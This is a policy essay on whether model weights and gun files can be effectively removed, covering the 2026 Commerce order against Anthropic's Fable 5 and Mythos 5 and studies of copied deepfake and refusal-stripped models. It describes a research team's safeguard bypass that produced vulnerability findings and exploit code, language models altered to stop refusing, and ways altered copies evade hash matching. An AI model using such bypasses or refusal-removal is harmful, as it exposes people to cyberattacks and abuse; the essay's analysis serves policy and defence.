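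In 2015 the group sued, arguing among other things that the rules violated its freedom of speech. It sought a preliminary injunction so that it could post files while the case continued. A federal appeals court refused in September 2016 without deciding the speech question. The group had not shown that its own injury outweighed the harm an injunction might do, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016).

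The court worried that if it allowed publication and the government later won, the files would remain online "essentially forever" on foreign websites (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016). Unlike a temporary ban, a temporary release can't be reversed. The same argument would help a government that wanted to hold back model weights until a court had ruled, though it is much weaker once the weights are public.

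The government had been winning the case but then settled. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, it did so on 29 June 2018, after the Supreme Court had declined to hear the group's appeal. The government promised to exempt the files from ITAR and approve them for "unlimited distribution" (agreement quoted in Snopes, 2018). State Department spokesperson Heather Nauert said the Justice Department had recommended settling because the government would probably lose on free-speech grounds.

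The exemption took effect on Friday 27 July, and the group resumed downloads that weekend (Fleishman, 2018, *3D-Printed Gun Downloads Halted by U.S. District Judge*). Several states sued, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle ordered the group to stop. He replaced that order with a longer injunction on 27 August. A federal judge later struck down the exemption.

Defense Distributed kept distributing its files by other means. From August to November 2018 it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In 2020 it put them back on its website, where it now screens customers and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. This screening keeps the files from foreigners, as export law was meant to do, but it began seven years after foreigners had downloaded them.

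### Whether a file counts as speech

In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to share with unlicensed people in the state any code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026) wrote for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

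Other appeals courts had been more generous to programmers, including in two cases about export controls on encryption software. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain their ideas to each other, although it later withdrew the opinion. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit protected source code in general and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

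Krause rejected that comparison. She reasoned that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can simply make a machine do something. She also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank.

Under her test, a court has to look at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people can read it
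- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine
- the purpose of the code
- what it communicates, if anything

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article from a University of Richmond law journal, calls this a new test and a new obstacle. But the court did not apply it to the gun files, because the group's complaint was too vague for the judges to tell which files would work in a printer and which were, for example, text documents about gun laws. The group had declined a lower court's offer to let it add details.

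Both sides have since simplified the ruling. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), a statement from the group's co-plaintiff, attributes the defeat largely to technicalities. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, from a gun-control organisation, says the ruling confirms that states may restrict such files. The foundation is right that the court left the status of these files open. But the ruling hurts publishers of code, who must now show that their files express something before the First Amendment applies.

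The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its brief on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

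Model weights would get a mixed result under Krause's test. They resemble functional code, because nobody can read a model's opinions or ideas in a file of numbers, and the file's main purpose is to make a computer produce outputs. But researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can examine them and check the researchers' results, which is communication between programmers. A university that releases a model with a paper about how it works would therefore have a better claim than someone who posts an adapter whose only use is to undress people in photographs.

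Even if weights count as speech, a government may be able to restrict them. In 2001 the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. An authority that ordered a host to remove a model for giving working attack instructions could make the same argument. The argument would be harder to make if the authority objected to the model's political answers.

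### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

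After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
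|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the letter and disables both models for everyone that night |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

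Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A geo-block, which X had used for the Wakeley video, would not have been enough, because IP addresses show only roughly where users are, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

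Some observers doubt that the wider shutdown was an accident. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable withdrawn for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it for everyone. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried to persuade the company to pause the release. That account supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

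### What Anthropic agreed to

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In his letter that day, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

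Fable 5 became available again after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release
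- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry

It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a bypass is. In the draft, the rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed about the severity of a single report.

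These are mostly promises about future conduct, but the government can press for them. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. He told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the supposedly voluntary process for new models (S&P Global, 2026).

### The cost to customers

Customers had Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most could switch to an older one, but businesses that had built products around Fable 5 had no warning. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, argued that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. That is a surprisingly strong claim about a product that had been on sale for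 three days, and Legion had an incentive to emphasize the harm because it was suing. Still, a small company that had just rebuilt its service would have had reason to worry.

In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh advised businesses to plan for models becoming unavailable and to consider spreading their work across several models. He acknowledged that this could be costly and inefficient.

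The restored model was also less useful for some purposes. Anthropic accepted that its new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users complained of more restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of the order's drawbacks therefore lasted after the government had lifted it.

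### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never with such a broad scope.

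Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the order's terms covered every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, and the firm finds no precedent for using the second provision that broadly.

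To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Letting an engineer from India copy a model's weights in San Francisco could count as an export to India.

It is much less clear that typing a question into Fable counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives an answer and never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed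 the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to a transfer of its abilities. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every chat with Fable a release of the model.

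The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another legal basis. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer about making a cyberweapon might be controlled technology. That would support an order against particular kinds of answers, but it is a weaker basis for stopping a foreign user from translating a letter, unless Anthropic's filters were too poor to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The June letter named the models and did not specify any category of answers.

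Model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but the rules exempt published software. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions this exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic, though it seems to suit open-weight models better, since anyone can download them. The government might therefore be able to use export law to stop a developer from releasing weights, but have much less power under it after the release.

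No court has settled any of this. Legion asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the government's powers, but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, notes that the case raised broader questions about the government's authority. An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court rules on it, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

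### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the administration's view. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. In Rozenshtein's summary of this account, the export order was a reluctant last resort. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call and told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

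Anthropic disputed the danger on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic added that perfect protection against bypasses is probably impossible at present, so withdrawing every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

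In the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much less capable model. If those findings are correct, someone who wanted these particular results could have obtained them from other models throughout the 19 days.

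Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its tests compared only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A skilled attacker who kept using the technique might have got further with Fable 5 than with a weaker model, although Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's distinctive hacking abilities. Anthropic also reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

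On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the bypass is more convincing. Anthropic names the models it tested, while the administration has mainly described how serious the problem was. The government also lifted the controls after a fix aimed at one technique, which makes more sense if the problem was narrow. Another possible explanation is that the government had by then done some of the work of strengthening its own defences. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until those defences were stronger, which might take a few weeks.

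The claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to judge. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the company believed the bypass was harmless, refusing was reasonable, but it also had a commercial reason to keep a new product on sale. That conflict of interest is a good argument for having someone other than the developer make the final decision.

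### Licensing without rules

Transformer accepts that the most dangerous models probably need government oversight, but describes the June order as the worst version of a licensing system. The government had published no threshold for how dangerous is too dangerous, and it acted only after customers had begun using the model. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, the institute's Adam Thierer objected that politically unpopular companies could suddenly have to pull models late on a Friday.

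Anthropic was unpopular with parts of the administration. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Critics therefore had good reason to suspect a political motive. But DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so concern about hacking abilities was not confined to Anthropic. OpenAI received this request before its model's wider release, whereas the order to Anthropic came after Fable 5 had been widely released.

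Members of Congress from both parties questioned the process. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

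Anthropic does not oppose this kind of power in principle. In its June statement, it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. In an essay days before the order, Amodei had similarly proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

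The administration could answer that Congress had not created such a process and that the government could not wait for one. That may justify using an old law in an emergency, but not issuing an order without reasons. Australian removal notices and the EU's one-hour orders also have to work quickly, yet both come with reasons and can be reviewed. Commerce could have sent Anthropic the technical evidence in confidence and allowed a review within days while the models stayed offline.

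### Why the order worked on a hosted model

Defense Distributed and Anthropic both complied, so the outcomes differed because of who had copies rather than how willing each was.

| Test | Gun files, 2013 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The group agreed to remove its files promptly, but after 100,000 downloads | Both models offline within hours |
| Completeness | Downloaded copies and torrents remained | Users had no copies of the weights |
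| Reach across borders | No effect on copies abroad | Worldwide |
| Errors | The group may have removed files that ITAR did not cover | All lawful use stopped, including by Americans |
| What came back | The same files, on other sites | The same models, with a stricter filter on Fable 5 |

Every request to Fable 5 had to pass through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could stop them all. But each person who downloaded the Liberator files had a working copy and could pass it on. If each downloader independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reposting the files, the chance that at least one of n downloaders would do so is 1 − 0.9999^n. For 100,000 downloaders, that is over 99.99%.

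An average of about 2,000 people downloaded the files each hour over those two days. If the State Department had acted after one hour, the same formula gives only about an 18% chance that someone would have spread the files further. The true chance would probably be higher, because people who want to spread a forbidden file tend to download it early. A very fast order might therefore contain a published file, but the department would have had to notice the Liberator, assess it and reach Wilson within about an hour.

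The 2026 order had limits too. It could stop Anthropic from serving Fable 5, but other companies' models could still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It also depended on the developer being an American company that took the threat of prosecution seriously.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, neither the letter nor the new classifier would have affected copies people had already downloaded.

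## What happens to open models after they are removed

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted them a few hours later. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, Android Authority reported. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face before the weights were deleted.

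Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 voluntarily, so no authority had to find the model, assess it or write an order. Even so, people copied it in the few hours before it was removed. But nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, and Microsoft may have made little effort to pursue the copies. More recent evidence covers tens of thousands of models, many of them made for purposes that the hosts prohibit.

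### Civitai's new rules in 2025

Civitai is a model host known for adapters that make image generators draw a particular person, character or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on the site that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 433 times each on average. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the paper examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

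On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and made content depicting real people harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors. The site still lost card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month, Civitai also banned all models of real people. It partly blamed new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the pressure came mainly from payment companies rather than from a removal order.

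Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. Using their list of deleted models, a reporter found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Users had begun saving models earlier in May, when they saw a ban coming, and Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short notice period before deleting anything. The notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave people more time to make copies.

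Many of the copies had uninformative names such as "Test model", so a moderator searching for a celebrity's name would have missed them. But the researchers' list included a hash for each deleted model, which Hugging Face could have used to find unaltered copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests.

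The 5,000 models are about 10% of those Civitai deleted. This is a minimum, because the reporter checked only one host and could not see private copies. The people saving models may also have started with the most popular ones, so the 5,000 could have accounted for much more than 10% of earlier downloads. Even so, the search did not find the other 90%, which casts doubt on the idea that all deleted models reappear.

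### How many harmful image models have copies

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured copying across eight sites. They searched for 99 keywords and used GPT-5 to pick out image models whose pages advertised a harmful use. They found 23,947 listings up to May 2026, about 95% of them adapters. This total counts each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately.

A listing counts as "harmful" here if at least one of seven hosts prohibits or restricts the advertised use. About three-quarters of the listings involve sexual content and 38% involve copyright or similar infringement, so many would be lawful in many countries. The most serious groups are smaller, with 1,105 listings advertising sexual images involving minors and 935 depicting real people.

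Two people checked a sample of 500 models and found that about 12% of the harm labels GPT-5 had assigned were wrong. The study also misses models with innocent descriptions, such as the disguised copies on Hugging Face.

The study reports that 40.76% of the models are mirrored on other sites and that 11.99% remain accessible after a ban. Both figures need care because one of the eight sites is an aggregator. It catalogues models from elsewhere and links to their files, so every listing on it is a copy by design. The aggregator accounts for most of the first figure and all of the second.

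| What the study counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings that declare themselves copies | 9,760 | 23,947 listings on all eight sites | 40.76% |
| The same, without the aggregator | 1,442 | 15,629 listings on the other seven sites | 9.2% |
| Aggregator listings whose originals Civitai no longer carries | 997 | 8,318 listings on the aggregator | 11.99% |
| The same 997 listings | 997 | 23,947 listings on all eight sites | 4.2% |

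These percentages don't measure how likely a banned model is to survive. To calculate that, Wang and colleagues would have needed the total number of models Civitai had banned, including those that vanished without a copy. The 997 survivors on the aggregator would be about 91% of the total if Civitai had banned 1,100 models, but only about 5% if it had banned 20,000.

The study also shows what happened after Civitai changed its rules in April 2025. That month had the largest spike in new listings in the dataset, and 62% of them were on the aggregator. Of the aggregator's new listings, 79% came from Civitai and appeared on 24 April, the day after the change. Civitai itself gained 451 harmful listings that month, which can be at most the remaining 38% of the total. The total was therefore at least about 1,180, so the aggregator added at least 570 listings on 24 April.

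This looks more like a backup than a migration, the term Wang and colleagues use. Hundreds of listings in a day suggest that a few people copied models in bulk, not that hundreds of developers left. Harmful uploads to Civitai also hardly changed, with 446 new listings in May. That doesn't prove the new rules failed, because Civitai allows the study's largest category, sexualised poses. The timing is only circumstantial evidence that the new rules caused the copying, though a coincidence seems unlikely.

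Some developers object to the copying. Four added long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the pages of 12 models, hoping that strict moderators elsewhere would delete unauthorised copies.

The aggregator has 2,099 listings that link to files on Hugging Face, and the researchers traced these to 3,820 files from 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories holding these files had a missing or empty description. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems, and few people will report a file if they can't tell what it does. Hugging Face could remove thousands of files by dealing with a few hundred accounts, but it would have to look for those accounts itself.

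### Language models without safeguards

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers language models deliberately altered to stop refusing dangerous requests. The researchers collected 17,727 candidates from Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted these into 3,471 altered originals, 8,164 compressed copies and some smaller groups, and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

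The originals have an average of 2.4 copies each. This average counts repositories, so it can include the same weights several times. Some of the copies may also be useless. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines compressed models in public collections that do not work at all.

The number of copies per original also varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

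At least 1,055 accounts produced altered models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of the three made 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public. 10a Labs therefore sees these redistributors as the main bottleneck in the supply and argues that removing originals does little to reduce availability.

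That argument is plausible, but 10a Labs inferred it from the number of copies and did not follow any models after their removal. One of the three large accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, along with its 936 compressed copies, about 11% of all those in the study. This rather supports the case for acting against redistributors, although 10a Labs maintains that the models persist elsewhere, without giving a count.

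### The chance of removing every copy

Suppose an original model has 2.4 copies, so 3.4 files are online, and hosts remove each file with a probability of 0.9. If the removals are independent, the chance that hosts remove every file is 0.9^3.4, or about 70%. At least one version of the model would therefore remain online in about 30% of cases.

The average of 2.4 copies per model is misleading because some models are copied much more than others. An original that nobody has copied has a 90% chance of disappearing. For a model with 9.4 copies, the average for the most copied producer, the chance that the original and all its copies disappear is 0.9^10.4, or about 33%. People tend to copy the models they want to use, so removal is most likely to fail for the models in greatest demand.

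It is also unrealistic to assume that each copy is removed independently. If one account holds all the copies, a host can remove them together. In the extreme case where all copies stay up or come down together, the chance of complete removal is 90%, however many there are. But a single copy on a site that ignores every request reduces that chance to zero. The aggregator in Wang and colleagues' study publishes neither a content policy nor a takedown procedure.

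Removal can also change the number of copies. In April and May 2025, users made more copies because they expected models to disappear. A calculation that starts with 3.4 files does not include any copies that people upload after hearing about the order.

Complete removal is a demanding standard, however, since most people will not find a single surviving file with a meaningless name.

### Why a downloaded model keeps its effect

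A downloaded model works as well after a year as it did on the first day, whereas attention to a post fades. The developer can't repair the model remotely because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can make users of an open-weight model install an update.

Suppose 100 people download a model at the start of each month, and everyone who has it uses it ten times a month. By month 12, 1,200 people are using it 12,000 times a month. Removal stops new downloads but leaves existing users alone:

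| Host removes the model | People who keep it | Later uses that year without removal | Later uses with removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After month 1 | 100 | 77,000 | 11,000 | 86% |
| After month 6 | 600 | 57,000 | 36,000 | 37% |
| After month 11 | 1,100 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 8% |

Removing an open model quickly matters because the number of people with the file keeps growing, not because interest fades. After a late removal, people keep using the model almost as much as before, whereas a deleted post gets no more views on that service. The example assumes that nobody who has the file shares it, which makes removal look more effective than it is.

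It also assumes that people never lose interest in a model, which makes removal look worse. Many will try a model once or switch to a better one. A hacking model can lose some of its value as companies fix the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a poison do not go out of date this way. Someone who downloads a model that can produce them may not need it for years, and then need it only once.

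### Whether removal still reduces use

One reason for pessimism is that people can make new models instead of finding copies of the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues found guides to making an adapter of a person from as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Altered language models have also become easier to produce. According to 10a Labs, output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after new software automated the work in November 2025. At that rate, producers could replace all 3,471 originals in just over ten months.

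The three large redistributors may also be replaceable if hosts close their accounts. Compressing a model is largely automated, and the accounts that do most of it have no special access to the originals. Their 52% share may only mean that other people see no reason to repeat the work.

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are pointless once such models exist. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find pirated copies. They add that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison with piracy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it. People who want a fake nude of a classmate have no legal alternative, so some would give up, but others might search harder.

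Evidence also suggests that ease of access affects how people use language models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the surge in altered models, around the time installing them became much easier. Of the applications' instructions, 43% mention one convenient installation service, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models, which that service offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

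This is only a correlation, and interest in building AI applications was growing anyway. The researchers also counted applications rather than users, and classed only a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. Still, the pattern suggests developers choose whatever is easiest to install, so removing a model from the most convenient service could matter more than deleting an obscure copy.

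The developer of Stable Diffusion, the image generator in Getty's lawsuit, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 models on Civitai that were based on version 2 and tagged as sexual, compared with 37,075 based on version 1. Users could have trained version 2 to make such images, but few did because they already had version 1. A later version, SDXL, became the basis for another 19,015 sexual models. A modest obstacle can therefore change which model people use, but it does little to reduce the total if an equally good substitute is easy to find.

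For the same reason, a ban by one host is much weaker than similar bans by several. After Civitai's changes, a second host, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and makers of such models were "running out of easy hosting options", according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share the hashes of models they remove, which would have caught unaltered copies of those removed from Civitai.

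Some companies also run harmful models on their own servers, so customers don't have to download them. Wang and colleagues found that two such companies offered 3,930 of the models they had identified. These companies can switch off a model for all their customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so they are better targets for takedown orders than another download page.

The case for removal is stronger for models that make fake nudes, because each teenager who gives up can mean one fewer victim, even if skilled users carry on. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, those who doubt that removal works are closer to the truth once copies have spread, because one determined user is enough to cause the harm.

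A host can close a redistributor's whole account or remove individual files. One of the three large accounts has published more than 26,000 models but contributed only 364 of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count, so closing it would take down thousands of other models, most of them presumably lawful. Removing only the copies would be fairer, but the account holder could upload them again.

### What evidence would settle the question

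Neither of the 2026 studies followed a fixed group of models from before removal to months afterwards. Researchers could list every model a host removes on one day, including those with no known copies, and search other sites for them after a day, a month and a year. They would also need download figures, since a surviving file that hardly anyone finds does much less harm than one that remains popular.

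If the copies regained most of the originals' monthly downloads within a few weeks, removal would look futile. Removal would be working if downloads stayed at a tenth of their earlier level, even if most models survived somewhere. Comparing the removed models with similar ones that the host left online would show whether interest was falling anyway. Researchers would also have to check whether users had switched to substitutes, ideally by tracking reports from victims as well as downloads.

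Existing download figures do not establish whether copies of removed models are more popular than the originals. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 23,000 downloads per listing on the aggregator and 1,500 on Civitai. However, a single listing with 19 million downloads accounts for about a tenth of the aggregator's total, and the figures do not separate downloads before a ban from those after it.

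Two events already make such a study possible. Wagner and Cetinic have the hashes of the models of real people that Civitai deleted, so researchers could trace unaltered copies well beyond the 5,000 on Hugging Face. They could also use the disappearance of the redistributor with 936 compressed copies to test whether closing such accounts limits access to the models. If other accounts replaced most of its copies within a month, closing large redistributors would achieve little. If many of those models became hard to find in compressed form, and fewer new applications used them, hosts would have good reason to start with the largest accounts.

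## What an order against model weights would have to specify

Removing an open model helps most in its first days online, before many people have copied it. To act that quickly, an authority would have to know in advance what its order should say. Existing removal orders suit web pages and videos, so several parts would need rewriting for a file of weights.

Suppose a user uploads Tansy-Bio, a fine-tune of an open-weight language model called Tansy, to a model host called Modelyard (three invented names). The page presents it as a laboratory assistant. A government laboratory finds that Tansy-Bio gives accurate, detailed help with making a virus spread more easily, which the original Tansy doesn't. An order to Modelyard could have these six parts:

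| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Material | The Tansy-Bio file and the compressed copies listed in a confidential annex, each with its hash. The agency may add other files after testing them |
| Addressee | Modelyard. Companies that run the model for customers receive separate orders |
| Deadline | Stop downloads within six hours. Search for listed files within 24 hours and block new uploads of them while the order lasts |
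| Territory | Modelyard's whole service, in every country |
| Penalty | A fine for leaving a listed file available, but none for missing an altered copy that the annex does not list |
| Review | The order lapses after 14 days unless an independent panel confirms it. Modelyard keeps one sealed copy and tells the uploader how to object |

### Naming the file, the family or the capability

The description of the material is the hardest part of the order to draft. The most precise way to identify a file is by its hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit anywhere in the file changes about half the digits of the hash. Two different files practically never share a hash. A host can automatically check every upload against a list of prohibited hashes, which makes a stay-down duty easy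 to obey.

The same precision makes a hash easy to evade. Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight rounds nearly all the weights, because each has only 16 possible codes, and further training also shifts them. Either step produces a new hash, as does editing a line of description stored in the file. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes fine-tuning that takes a few hours on a graphics card costing about $1,200.

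The order could instead name Tansy-Bio "and its derivatives", or any model with the dangerous capability.

| What the order names | What the host must do | What it misses | What it wrongly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash | Compare two numbers | Every altered copy | Almost nothing |
| A model and its derivatives | Test each model's ancestry | Separate models trained to imitate its answers | Harmless relatives |
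| A capability | Test each model's behaviour, with expert help | Abilities the testers fail to bring out | Capable general models with many lawful uses |

An order that names a capability would target the danger most directly, but it would make Modelyard assess the virology capabilities of every upload. In the Facebook case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out requiring hosts to make that kind of independent assessment. Naming derivatives looks like a workable compromise if hosts can recognise them reliably.

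### Lineage tests and fingerprints

A lineage test checks whether two models share an origin. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the units inside a network's layers have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models were trained separately, their units should match no better in their actual order than after a random shuffle, whereas if one model descends from the other, the actual order usually matches far better. The test gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely.

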